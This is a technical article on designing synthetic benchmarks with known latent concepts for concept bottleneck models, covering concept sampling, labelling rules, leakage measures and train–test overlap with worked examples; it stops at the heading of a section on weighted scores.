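# Building synthetic benchmarks with known latent concepts and verified label structure

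## What a synthetic concept benchmark is and why it is built

A synthetic concept benchmark is an artificial dataset for testing machine learning models. Its builder knows which human-meaningful properties, called concepts, each example has and which rule turned them into its label. "Has pointed feet" is a concept of a drawing of a robot, and "shows a bone spur" is a concept of a knee x-ray. The label is the answer the model has to give, such as which of two kinds of robot the drawing shows or how severe the arthritis is. A program makes each example by sampling a value for every concept, applying explicit rules to obtain the label, and rendering the concepts as an image, a text or a row of numbers. At test time the model receives only the rendered input, while the builder keeps the list of concept values, called the latent concept vector.

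Most of these benchmarks serve research on concept bottleneck models (CBMs), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In a CBM, one part, g, predicts the concepts from the input x, and another, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). A radiologist can therefore see that the model predicted a bone spur from an x-ray. If that prediction is wrong, she can correct it before f computes the label, which is called an intervention. On knee x-rays graded from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such gains depend on each output of g representing the concept it is named after, which researchers can test only against correct concept values.

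### The generating model

Write c for the latent concept vector, y for the label, x for the input and K for the knowledge base, which is the set of explicit rules (logical, arithmetic or probabilistic) that turn concepts into a label. With "~" for "drawn from", the program produces each example as follows:

- c ~ p(c)
- y ~ p(y | c; K)
- x ~ p(x | c)

The distribution p(c) sets how often each combination of concepts occurs, and the combinations that occur in a dataset form its support. The distribution p(y | c; K) gives the probability of each label for fixed concepts, which is always 0 or 1 under a purely logical rule. The rendering distribution p(x | c) covers everything that can differ between two pictures with the same concept vector.

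*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) represents that variation as a separate set of style factors. The program samples the style independently of the concepts, and the style affects the input but not the label. In the paper's example of adding two handwritten digits, the digits are the concepts, the sum is the label and the handwriting is the style. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) uses the same structure.

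Any property of the input that the labelling rule does not use is a distractor. Distractors can be stylistic properties or sampled concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of fictional robots whose main labelling rule uses neither hand shape nor colour scheme. Hand shape is a concept that the program samples along with the other body parts, while colour is a stylistic property that it adds only when it draws the robot.

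### A tile with three concepts

A much smaller generator is enough to show most of what can go right or wrong. It makes tiles. Three tosses of a fair coin decide whether the tile shows a triangle or a square (c1), whether it is striped or plain (c2), and whether it has a border (c3). A fourth toss decides the colour d, red or blue. The knowledge base is a single rule:

y = c1 AND (c2 OR c3)

A tile is positive, in other words, when it shows a triangle that is striped, bordered or both. Colour is a distractor.

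| Triangle (c1) | Striped (c2) | Bordered (c3) | Label (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the eight equally likely combinations are positive, so a random tile is positive with probability 3/8. Including colour, there are sixteen possible tiles. Six are positive, of which three are red and three are blue.

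Suppose a CBM receives a plain triangle with a thin border and wrongly outputs label 0. If its predicted concepts were (1, 0, 0), g failed to detect the border and f applied the rule correctly, so a user can correct the label by setting c3 to 1. If the predicted concepts were (1, 0, 1), g was correct and the error is in f. The builder can tell these cases apart because they know both the true concept vector and the rule. This is the main reason for making such data. Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks to diagnose models rather than rank them.

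### Where annotated real datasets fall short

The alternative to a synthetic benchmark is to pay people to label the concepts in real photographs or x-rays, which is expensive because a task with m concepts multiplies the cost of annotation by m. CUB, the most popular dataset of this kind, has 11,788 bird photographs and 312 concepts, which comes to more than 3.6 million separate judgements.

Researchers have therefore reused a handful of datasets, most of which were not designed for training models on concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) published since 2020 and examined the ten most common datasets.

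| Dataset | Task | Examples | Concepts | Papers | Problems with the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | bird species | 11,788 | 312 | 72 | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| AwA2 | animal species | 37,322 | 85 | 22 | noisy, missing, no clear use |
| CelebA | facial attributes | 202,599 | 40 | 21 | noisy, subjective, no clear use |
| SkinCon | skin lesion type | 3,230 | 48 | 15 | noisy, subjective |
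| Derm7pt | melanoma | 2,022 | 7 | 10 | subjective |
| CheXpert | chest abnormalities | 224,316 | 14 | 7 | noisy, missing, subjective |
| OAI | severity of knee arthritis | 36,369 | 10 | 6 | missing (noise not checkable) |
| PH2 | melanoma | 200 | 7 | 4 | subjective |
| CEBaB | restaurant rating | 15,089 | 4 | 4 | noisy, missing, subjective, no clear use |
| DTD | material texture | 5,640 | 47 | 4 | subjective, no clear use |

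Each of the ten has at least one problem. "No clear use" means that correcting a concept would have no evident practical purpose, as when a model predicts attractiveness from other facial features.

The usual repairs to the concept labels in CUB and OAI create problems of their own. In CUB, a single crowdworker, not a bird expert, supplied each annotation, and one worker might call a belly red where another called it reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, they recorded black wings for every crow. They then dropped the rarer concepts, which left 112 of the 312. The vote removes much of the noise, but it also makes every recorded concept a function of the species. A young bird, or a female that looks unlike the male, gets the concepts of its species whether or not the photograph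 shows them. The species label now determines the concepts, the reverse of what the generating model assumes.

In OAI, the set of knee x-rays, radiologists assessed most of the clinical concepts only for participants who had reached a certain grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and recorded the concepts as absent. That is a reasonable guess about healthy knees, but it means that whether a value was observed or guessed depends on the arthritis grade, which the model has to predict. It also left most x-rays of the two lowest grades with identical concepts, so the researchers had to merge those grades.

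Even with cleaner annotation, nobody can say for certain which concepts in real data matter to the label, or whether the list of concepts is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of a model that has to recognise reptiles from a list of concepts that omits scales. He considers incomplete lists the normal case. He points out that CBMs whose concepts come from automated pipelines still tend to be less accurate than ordinary neural networks with no concept layer, which suggests that their lists lack something the images contain. Poor concept detection could produce the same gap, however, and the two explanations are hard to separate on real data. Real datasets also usually lack a rule to check against. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning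 Shortcuts*, note that datasets such as CUB come with concept labels but without a knowledge base connecting them to the answer.

A low score on CUB may therefore reflect a weak architecture, wrong annotations or a missing concept. With a synthetic generator, a researcher can vary one of these and hold the rest fixed. Not every synthetic dataset makes this easy. Skirzyński and colleagues compared their own generators with the synthetic data in six earlier papers and found that none of the six had a setting for changing the labelling rule. They also report that such datasets are rarely public and that researchers often build them for a single question.

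### Measuring information in bits

Checking a benchmark requires a way to state how much one variable reveals about another. The standard tools are entropy and mutual information.

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable Y, it is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A once B is known.

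Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a witness reports the result. If the witness is always right, the report removes all the uncertainty, and the mutual information between coin and report is 1 bit. If the witness is right three times in four, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If the witness guesses at random, the mutual information is 0 bits, which means the coin and the report are independent.

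The tile's label, positive with probability 3/8, has an entropy of 0.95 bits, and its colour provides none of them.

Conditional mutual information, I(A; B | C), is the information that B adds about A once C is known. In Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, a list of concepts is complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the label Y once the concepts C are known. In the generating model, this quantity is exactly zero as long as c contains every concept in the rule, because the program computes the label from c alone. The builder can also make the list incomplete on purpose, as in the robots benchmark, where elbows help determine the label but are not among the concepts that a model learns.

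### Label leak and concept leakage

Two different faults go by the name of leakage, and confusing them leads to the wrong repair.

A label leak is a fault in the dataset that lets a distractor help predict the label. If a bug in the tile program painted every positive tile red and every negative tile blue, colour would carry all 0.95 bits of information about the label, and a model could score perfectly without detecting a single triangle. Koh and colleagues built such a leak deliberately. They cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then shuffled the pairing for the test images. An ordinary neural network mislabelled about 17% of birds in the original photographs and 63% in the shuffled ones. The CBMs did better but still got about half wrong, so a concept bottleneck is only a partial defence against a label leak.

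Concept leakage occurs when a model's concept predictions carry information about the label beyond the values of the concepts. It is a fault in the model and can occur even when the dataset is clean. For example, a CBM might score "striped" at 0.1 for every plain tile, 0.7 for striped squares and 0.9 for striped triangles. Rounded to yes or no, these scores are all correct. But if only the triangles among the striped tiles have a positive label, the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 reveals the label. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) object in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that such a score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. High concept accuracy does not rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) also warns.

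Published definitions of concept leakage can give different amounts of leakage for the same model on synthetic data. Espinosa Zarlenga compares, one concept at a time, how much information the prediction and the true value carry about the label. For the leaky tile model, the true value of "striped" carries about 0.05 bits and the prediction about 0.55, so the measured leakage is half a bit. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) instead uses I(y; ĉ | c), the information that the whole vector of predicted scores ĉ adds once the yes-or-no values c are known. On the tile, this measure is zero for any model whose yes-or-no values are all correct, however much it leaks, because those values already determine the label. It would equal half a bit for the leaky model only if the builder removed "triangle" from the list of concepts.

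Removing "triangle" also shows why not everyone regards concept leakage as harmful. A model that used only the true values of "striped" and "bordered" could label at most 62.5% of tiles correctly, but it could reach 87.5% with the leaky "striped" score in place of the true value. Espinosa Zarlenga argues on such grounds that some leakage is benign when the concept list is incomplete, provided that interventions still work. The drawback is that a user who reads 0.9 for "striped" can't tell that the score partly reflects whether the tile has a triangle. Whether to accept this depends on whether the user needs accurate labels or readable reasons, a choice that should not arise on a benchmark with a complete concept list.

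A generator can produce a flawed dataset, so the builder needs to check three things before training a model on it. The first is whether each concept in the labelling rule carries information about the label in the sampled data. The border would carry none if the sampler never drew a bordered tile. The second is whether the labels determine the concepts. The tile rule is unchanged if stripes and borders are swapped, so a model could confuse the two throughout and still predict every training label correctly, an error known as a reasoning shortcut. The third is whether the distractors, including colour, are uninformative about the label.

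## Sampling the latent concepts

A builder can choose the distribution of concepts, p(c), by listing every combination of values, drawing each concept independently, drawing the concepts together so that they correlate, or drawing them and then adjusting the result until it obeys stated rules. p(c) also depends on whether the builder draws the concepts first and computes the label from them, or picks the label first and looks for concepts that fit it.

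### Listing every combination

When there are few concepts, the builder can list every combination, as Skirzyński and colleagues do for their robots. Seven features have two values each: the head and body are each square or round, the ears square or triangular, the mouth open or closed, and the knees, elbows and antennae each present or absent. Feet come in ten subtypes, five flat and five pointy, and hands come in six, three round and three angular. That makes 2⁷ × 10 × 6 = 7,680 robots. The builder sets p(c) by choosing how often to sample each robot, for example to balance the two classes, make a concept rare or leave out one kind of foot.

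Listing the whole population also lets the builder calculate its properties exactly. Skirzyński and colleagues can state, for instance, that only 8% of their robots lie close enough to the boundary of the main labelling rule for chance to noticeably affect the label.

The method fails once there are many concepts, because each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of possible combinations. Twelve concepts have 4,096 combinations, and a hundred have more than 10³⁰.

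### Independent and correlated draws

The simplest way to sample the concepts is to toss a separate coin for each one, as the tile program does. Biasing a coin can make its concept rare. Because the concepts are independent, any link a model learns between stripes and borders must come from the labels, the rendering or the model itself.

Real concepts are rarely independent, however. A bird with a yellow belly is more likely than other birds to have a yellow crown, and some models use such correlations. When one concept is corrected in a stochastic concept bottleneck model, the model also updates its predictions for correlated concepts. Data with independent concepts can't test this feature, because correcting one concept gives no information about the others.

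Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore generate data with built-in correlations, and they credit earlier work by Marcinkevičs and colleagues as the inspiration. Their recipe draws correlated numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution and cuts them at zero to obtain yes-or-no concepts. It produces 50,000 examples with 100 concepts each:

1. Fill a matrix W of 100 rows and 10 columns with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
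2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ = WWᵀ + D, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. For each example, draw a vector η of 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ.
4. Set concept i to 1 if ηᵢ is at least zero, and to 0 otherwise.
5. Create a neural network h with random weights that turns 100 numbers into 1,500.
6. Compute the input x = h(η) + ε, where ε is standard normal noise.
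7. Create a linear function g of the concepts with random weights.
8. Set the label to 1 if g(c) is at least as large as its median over the dataset, and to 0 otherwise.

Each row of W describes one concept with ten random numbers. Concepts with similar rows have positively correlated entries in η, and concepts with opposed rows have negatively correlated ones. With ten columns, a typical correlation is about 0.3, positive or negative. Adding columns would weaken the correlations.

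Cutting the numbers at zero also weakens the correlations. If two entries of η have correlation ρ, both concepts are present with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), a standard result for normal variables. For ρ = 0.5 this probability is 1/3, compared with 1/4 for independent concepts, and the correlation between the concepts is only 1/3. Every concept is present in about half of the examples because η has mean zero. Raising a concept's cut-off makes it rarer.

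In step 6 the program computes the input from η rather than from the concepts. Two examples with the same concepts can therefore have different inputs, and noise can easily hide whether an entry of η is just above or just below zero. The five models that Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained on this data detected concepts with 61 to 62% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The list of concepts is still complete, since the label depends on c alone.

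Correlated draws are also useful for studying incomplete concept lists. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) adapts a linear-Gaussian generator from Parisini and colleagues. The task depends on five concepts in the model's concept list and on 2, 5, 10 or 15 unobserved concepts left out of it. A parameter ω, between 0.10 and 0.90, sets how much the unobserved concepts contribute to the task. The paper uses three covariance structures: all concepts are independent, the listed concepts are independent of the unobserved ones as a group, or the whole covariance matrix is random.

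A known concept that correlates with an unobserved one can partly stand in for it, so two datasets with the same ω but different covariance structures can differ in how much information the model lacks. With only five known concepts, Verghese and colleagues could test all 32 sets of concepts that a user might correct and all 120 orders of correcting the five. With 50 concepts from the CUB bird photographs, they could test only a random sample of 512 orders.

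### Draws that obey rules

Some concepts are related more strictly than by correlation. For example, nobody can log in to a locked account. *ReCBM* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds relations of this kind into synthetic data about access to computer accounts. The data is used to test a model that repairs unreliable concept predictions using related concepts. Each example has 12 yes-or-no concepts, such as "password verified" and "account locked", and one of four labels: normal access, credential anomaly, device or location anomaly, and policy block or privilege risk.

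The program picks a label, with equal probability for all four, and then draws each concept independently with a probability that depends on the label. "Login succeeds", for instance, has a probability of 0.94 under normal access and 0.01 under credential anomaly. The resulting vector may contradict itself, so the program adjusts it in four steps:

1. Five pairs of concepts tend to occur together. If only one concept of a pair is present, the program switches on the other with probability 0.85.
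2. Five implications have the form "if A, then B". The program applies them until they add nothing more. Too many failed attempts lock the account, for example, and a locked account leads to a policy block.
3. Four pairs of concepts exclude each other. If both are present, the program switches one off. "Login succeeds" always gives way to a locked account or a policy block.
4. The program applies the implications and exclusions once more, because enforcing one relation can affect another.

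Only 459 of the 4,096 combinations of 12 concepts satisfy all the implications and exclusions. The adjustment changes how often concepts occur. Under credential anomaly, "multi-factor authentication verified" starts with a probability of 0.08 and is paired with "password verified", which starts at 0.35. The adjustment raises the probability of "multi-factor authentication verified" to about 0.36. Because the starting probabilities don't reliably predict the frequencies in the finished data, a builder who uses such a procedure should measure those frequencies in the output.

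The program can instead discard any draw that breaks a rule and draw again, which gives a different distribution. Suppose every bordered tile must also be striped. If the program adds stripes to plain bordered tiles, three-quarters of all tiles end up striped. If it discards those tiles, two-thirds do. Either way, the rule makes the border irrelevant to the label, because c1 AND (c2 OR c3) gives the same label as c1 AND c2 on every tile that can occur.

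Sui and colleagues multiply the finished concepts by a fixed random matrix and add noise to produce an input of 32 numbers. They also add a random offset shared by all examples with the same label. This offset leaks the label, which complicates any comparison of label accuracy on this data, because a model that picks up the offset can score well even with poor concepts.

### Choosing the label first

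The program that generates the ReCBM data does not compute the label from the finished concepts, so the data have no labelling rule in the usual sense. About 3% of the examples labelled "normal access" have the concept "login blocked by policy".

Label-first sampling can also follow rules that link concepts to labels. In SDD-OIA, a dataset from the rsbench suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, a model predicts from a 3D traffic scene whether a car can go, stop, turn left or turn right. The dataset's generator picks a label, chooses concepts that yield it under the traffic rules, and then renders the scene.

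This order gives direct control over how often each label occurs. Either a red light or a pedestrian requires the car to stop. If each were present in half of the scenes, independently of the other, at least three-quarters of the scenes would call for a stop. Some other tasks nearly require this order. Skirzyński and colleagues built a second benchmark in which a model judges whether a completed Sudoku board is valid, which requires 27 conditions to hold. A randomly filled board almost never meets them all, so the program constructs valid boards and corrupts some of them to obtain an equal number of invalid ones. The method of corruption affects which concepts fail together. For example, swapping two digits within a row leaves the row correct but breaks two columns.

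A builder can sample either concepts or labels first, because the same joint distribution can be written as p(c) p(y | c) or p(y) p(c | y). Problems arise when the builder chooses p(y) and p(c | y) for convenience, because together they determine p(c), which the builder may never check.

Suppose the builder wants half of the tiles to be positive and draws uniformly from the combinations that fit each label. Each of the three positive combinations then has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and each of the five negative ones has probability 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10. The covariance of two yes-or-no concepts is the probability that both are present minus the product of their separate probabilities. This covariance was zero for every pair under the original coin tosses.

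For stripes (c2) and border (c3):

- P(c2 = 1) = 2/6 + 2/10 = 8/15, and P(c3 = 1) is the same by symmetry
- P(c2 = 1 and c3 = 1) = 1/6 + 1/10 = 4/15
- covariance = 4/15 − (8/15)² = −4/225 ≈ −0.018

For triangle (c1) and stripes (c2):

- P(c1 = 1) = 3/6 + 1/10 = 3/5
- P(c1 = 1 and c2 = 1) = 2/6 = 1/3
- covariance = 1/3 − (3/5 × 8/15) = 1/75 ≈ +0.013

Triangle and border have the same covariance as triangle and stripes. The covariance of stripes and border is negative because of the positive tiles. A positive tile that lacks one must have the other, so their covariance among positive tiles is −1/9. Among negative tiles it is +1/25. Stripes and borders are both more common on positive tiles, which adds a further positive amount to the total. When 3/8 of the tiles are positive, as under the coin tosses, these contributions cancel exactly. Raising the share to 1/2 gives the positive tiles more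 weight and makes the total negative.

On the tile the effect is tiny, since knowing whether there is a border now gives about 0.004 bits about the stripes. The effect is larger for labels that are rarer before balancing. If ten concepts are each set by a fair coin flip and an example is positive only when all ten show heads, one example in 1,024 is positive. Balancing those labels in the same way gives any two of the ten concepts a correlation of about 1/3, so a model could use one concept to guess another without detecting it in the input. Colour remains harmless on the tile, because half of the tiles with each label are still red.

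Label-dependent probabilities can create even stronger links between concepts. In ReCBM's initial draws, "administrator account" and "login succeeds" occur together in about 2% of examples, compared with the 12% expected if they were independent. The builders specified no relation between the two, but "administrator account" is common under policy block or privilege risk, while "login succeeds" is common under normal access and device or location anomaly. ReCBM starts its search for exclusions by looking for pairs that occur together less often than independence predicts, as this pair does. A model may therefore learn a relation from this data that is true of the examples but missing from the builders' list.

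There are often better ways to balance the labels than label-first sampling. If the tile program draws a triangle two times in three, then P(y = 1) = 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and all three concepts stay independent. Vandenhirtz and colleagues cut their score at the median, and Skirzyński and colleagues choose the constant term of their main rule so that both kinds of robot are equally likely. Both methods adjust the rule and leave p(c) unchanged. When the rule is fixed and positive examples are very rare, label-first sampling may be the only practical choice. In that case, the builder should measure the covariances this creates and publish them with the dataset. Experiments with SimpleLogic's logic puzzles showed that the order of sampling can also change which superficial cues predict the label.

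### Rare and held-out combinations

A builder who controls p(c) can use different distributions for training and testing. Skirzyński and colleagues do this with the robots' feet. They train on a skewed sample to imitate real annotation, in which people can list only the concepts they have seen.

| Foot subtypes | Training, main rule | Test, main rule | Training, second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pointy four-sided, flat five-sided | 30% each | 10% each | 49% each |
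| pointy square, pointy rounded, flat square, flat trapezoid | 10% each | 10% each | 0.5% each |
| pointy trapezoid, pointy three-sided, flat rounded, flat L-shaped | absent | 10% each | absent |

Under the main rule, four in ten test robots have a foot subtype that never occurs in training. If the annotators listed one concept for each of the six subtypes they saw, all six are false for such a robot. The list then can't record whether the robot's feet are pointy, even though the label depends on it.

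The second rule tests rarity. A subtype with a share of 0.5% appears in about 19 of 3,800 training images. A concept detector that misses it loses almost no average accuracy, so the builder needs to report accuracy for each subtype separately.

A benchmark can hold out a combination of values even when each value appears in training. In two of Bortolotti and colleagues' tasks, the model has to add two handwritten digits but sees only some of the possible pairs in training. MNAdd-EvenOdd contains pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits, so the model sees both 2 and 3 but never the two together. MNAdd-Half uses only certain pairs of digits from 0 to 4. Bortolotti and colleagues restrict the pairs deliberately, because missing pairs can create reasoning shortcuts.

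What a test on held-out combinations measures depends on whether the training data determine the right answer. In a CBM with a linear label predictor f, f compares a weighted sum of the concepts with a threshold. If the builder holds out only the striped, bordered triangle, f can fit the remaining labels only by giving both stripes and border a positive weight. It must then label the held-out tile correctly if g detects the concepts. If the builder instead holds out the plain, bordered triangle, the simpler rule c1 AND c2 fits every training label, and the weight on the border can be positive, zero or slightly negative. An error on the held-out tile would then not indicate poor learning, because the training labels give no evidence that a border matters.

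### One robot in several colours

When a benchmark has several pictures of each combination of concepts, splitting it by picture can put the same combination in both the training and test sets. Skirzyński and colleagues render each robot in four colour schemes and pool the pictures. They draw 10,000 test pictures from the pool, then 3,800 training pictures with the required shares of foot subtypes, and keep the rest for validation. They don't mention keeping all pictures of one robot in the same set, so the same robot could appear in red in the training set and in blue in the test set.

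A rough calculation suggests that this would happen often. If the pool contains four pictures of each of the 7,680 robots, or 30,720 in total, about 33% of them go into the test set. For a given training picture, the chance that at least one of the other three pictures of the same robot is in the test set is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. About 28% of test pictures would show a robot that also occurs in training. Among the test robots with familiar feet, the figure would be about 47%.

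Accuracy on those pictures shows that a model can recognise a familiar body in a new colour. It is weaker evidence that the model can classify a body it has never seen, because a large enough network could memorise bodies with their labels. Memorisation can't help with robots that have unseen feet, since the training set contains no pictures of them. Any memorisation would therefore raise accuracy only on familiar feet and make the gap between familiar and unfamiliar feet look larger than it is.

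Assigning each robot, in all its colours, to one side of the split prevents the same body from appearing in both training and test sets, but concept vectors still repeat. When feet count only as flat or pointy, the seven concepts that a model learns under the main rule have 128 combinations, each shared by 60 robots, so almost every combination in the test set will also occur in training. A split by robot can therefore test whether g detects concepts on new bodies, but testing whether f handles concept vectors absent from training requires holding out combinations.

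The sampling method determines how much the concept combinations in the training and test sets overlap. The ReCBM data have 12,000 training examples and at most 459 permitted combinations, so most test examples repeat a concept vector from training. With 100 concepts, the Gaussian recipe gives almost every example a unique combination, so an ordinary random split already tests new combinations.

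## Deriving labels from a knowledge base

After sampling a concept vector, the program applies the knowledge base to obtain the label. The knowledge base can be a logical formula, a set of equations, a list of conditions, a statement about several objects, a causal network or a weighted score. This choice affects how often each label occurs, how much harm one wrongly predicted concept does, and the highest accuracy any model could achieve.

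### Logical formulas

A standard way to write a logical rule is conjunctive normal form (CNF), in which clauses are joined by AND and each clause consists of concepts or negated concepts joined by OR. The tile rule, c1 AND (c2 OR c3), is already in CNF. Bortolotti and colleagues supply the rules of their tasks in DIMACS, a common file format for such formulas. The tile rule's two clauses would be the lines "1 0" and "2 3 0". Each nonzero number stands for a concept, a minus sign would negate it, and the zero ends the clause. The generator, the model and any checking program can all read the same file, so they can't end up with different versions of the rule.

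In MNLogic, one of these tasks, the formula is random. The input is a row of handwritten zeros and ones, each giving the value of one concept, and the label is 1 if those values satisfy the formula. For example, if the formula is (c1 OR c2) AND (c1 OR NOT c2) and the picture shows a 0 followed by a 1, the first clause holds because c2 is 1. The second fails because c1 and NOT c2 are both 0, so the label is 0.

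Users of the MNLogic generator choose the number of concepts, the number of clauses m and the number of concepts per clause ℓ. The last two settings largely determine how often each label occurs. A clause over ℓ different concepts is false for one in 2^ℓ combinations of their values, so a random formula is true for a fraction (1 − 2^−ℓ)^m of combinations on average. With three concepts per clause, five clauses give about 51% positive examples and twenty clauses give about 7%.

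### Equations

The concepts in MNMath, from the same suite, are handwritten digits from 0 to 9, and the rules are equations. One example has two equations over four digits:

- y1 = 2c1 + c2
- y2 = c3 + c4

The digits 2, 2, 3 and 4 give the label (6, 7). Users can change the number of equations and digits and define operations other than addition.

The 10,000 four-digit strings map to only 532 different labels. One string gives (0, 0), 32 give (6, 7), and the most common labels come from 50 strings each. If all strings are equally likely, a model that always gave one of the most common labels would be right only 0.5% of the time, so high accuracy is hard to reach by guessing. But high accuracy doesn't prove that the model read the digits correctly, because so many strings share a label.

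### Conditions that must all hold

The Sudoku benchmark by Skirzyński and colleagues has 27 concepts, one for each row, column and 3 × 3 block. Each concept is true if its row, column or block contains every digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The board is valid when all 27 are true, so the label is the product of the 27 concept values.

The builders can't draw these concepts one by one, because they all depend on the same 81 digits. The program builds whole boards instead:

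1. A solver finds a valid board. It has 729 yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of row, column and digit, and 324 constraints. These require one digit in every cell, and every digit once in each row, column and block. Random weights on the variables lead the solver to different boards.
2. The program derives more valid boards by exchanging digits throughout, such as all 1s with all 2s, or by reordering rows or columns that run through the same blocks.
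3. To make an invalid board, it applies between one and nine corruptions to a valid one. It can swap entries within a row or column, exchange whole rows or columns that run through different blocks, or duplicate a digit.
4. It recomputes all 27 concepts from the corrupted board.

The last step is necessary because a corruption doesn't always break the rules one would expect. Exchanging two whole rows leaves every row and column correct, so only blocks can fail, and on some boards they don't. Suppose row 1 of a valid board reads 123 456 789 and row 4 reads 231 564 897. Exchanging them leaves the same digits in every block, so the board is still valid, and a builder who labelled every corrupted board invalid would mislabel it.

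A long conjunction makes the label very sensitive to errors in concept detection, because a single wrong concept changes the label of a valid board. If each of m detectors errs independently with probability ε, a model that applies the rule to their outputs mislabels a valid board with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 1%, this is 11% on a 4 × 4 board (12 concepts), 24% on a 9 × 9 board (27 concepts), and 38% on a 16 × 16 board (48 concepts). The builder can make the task harder by using a larger board, without changing the image quality.

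### Rules about objects and their relations

A fixed list of concepts is awkward when examples contain different numbers of objects. In 1980 Ryszard Michalski published a puzzle of this kind with ten trains, five eastbound and five westbound. The task is to find a rule that separates them by the properties of their cars. *V-LoL* (Helff, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) turns the puzzle into a generator of 3D-rendered trains. Each car has a position, colour, length, wall type, roof, number of axles, and number and type of loads. The user writes the rule in the logic programming language Prolog. The generator runs the rule on each sampled train and labels it eastbound if it satisfies the rule and westbound if not.

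One of the rules, Theory X, labels a train eastbound if it has a short, closed car, or if a car carrying a barrel is anywhere behind a car carrying a golden vase. The Prolog program first checks whether the front car is short and closed, then whether it carries a golden vase and some later car carries a barrel. If neither is true, the program drops the front car and repeats the checks on the rest of the train.

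One train has three long, open cars that carry, from front to back, a golden vase, a diamond and a barrel. It is eastbound. A train with the same cars in the opposite order is westbound. A model that only detects which cars are present can't tell these trains apart.

Relational rules can also involve arithmetic. Under the numerical rule of Helff and colleagues, a train is eastbound if some car's position equals both its number of loads and its number of axles. Cars have two or three axles, so only the second car (with two loads and two axles) or the third (with three of each) can meet the condition.

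The third rule, called complex, shows how one alternative can dominate the others. Two of its three alternatives compare car positions with numbers of axles and loads, and the other requires only that the train has three differently coloured cars. If the program draws each car's colour uniformly from the five available, 77% of four-car trains have at least three colours, which is enough to make them eastbound.

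Helff and colleagues balance the two labels by discarding surplus trains before rendering, but the number of colours still helps predict the label. No westbound train has three colours, and at least 77% of eastbound four-car trains do. On a balanced set of four-car trains, a model that only counted colours would therefore be right at least 88% of the time. The difficulty of a written rule can be a poor guide to the difficulty of the task, so it is worth calculating how accurately each part of the rule predicts the label on its own.

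Some relational rules have the opposite problem and are almost never true. In CLE4EVR, a task from Bortolotti and colleagues' suite, an image of several objects is positive if at least two have the same colour and shape. With ten colours and ten shapes, three objects drawn uniformly at random contain such a pair only 3% of the time.

In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) build text datasets with both kinds of rule. In their SHOES data, whether a shoe suits a business occasion depends only on its own properties, such as colour or material. In their ZENDO data, labels also depend on relations between pieces. For example, a scene might be positive if a red object is on the left or a green object is next to a blue one. Each dataset has one, two or three rules, and an example is positive if it satisfies any of them.

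### Planted causes

The rules so far compute a label from concepts but don't specify how the concepts affect one another. In a structural causal model, every variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes, called its parents, and random noise. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) presents OpenHypBench, a benchmark built from such models that tests whether a system can discover what drives a yes-or-no outcome. It has 15 tasks, each with 53 to 65 visible variables and between one and ten million rows. The variable names and typical values come from real public datasets, but the builders create the causal relations themselves.

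A planted mechanism might state that more than 47 days since the last purchase raises a customer's probability of leaving by six percentage points. The specification lists the variables, the form of the relation, its direction, the customers it applies to and the size of the effect. The builders draw each mechanism as a graph of causes and effects and combine the graphs into one model per task. The program then draws the variables that have no parents and computes the others in order, always causes before effects. The 351 mechanisms have seven forms:

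| Form | How the variable affects the outcome | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | only beyond a cut-off | 30 |
| Non-monotone | most strongly at both extremes or in a middle band | 47 |
| Derived feature | through a ratio, product or difference with another variable | 50 |
| Interaction reversal | in opposite directions, depending on another variable | 71 |
| Subpopulation | only within a certain group | 57 |
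| Simpson's reversal | in one direction within groups, while the overall association has the other | 47 |
| Mediation | by changing an intermediate variable | 49 |

A causal model lets the builders separate causes from correlates with more certainty than observations alone would allow. Some variables, called decoys, share a cause with a variable that affects the outcome, but changing them does not change the outcome. To test a claim about a variable, the evaluation program sets it to chosen values, recomputes everything that depends on it and compares the outcomes over 60,000 paired samples. A claimed effect size counts as correct if it is within 10% of the measured one, so a six-point effect allows claims from 5.4 to 6.6 points.

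### A weighted score

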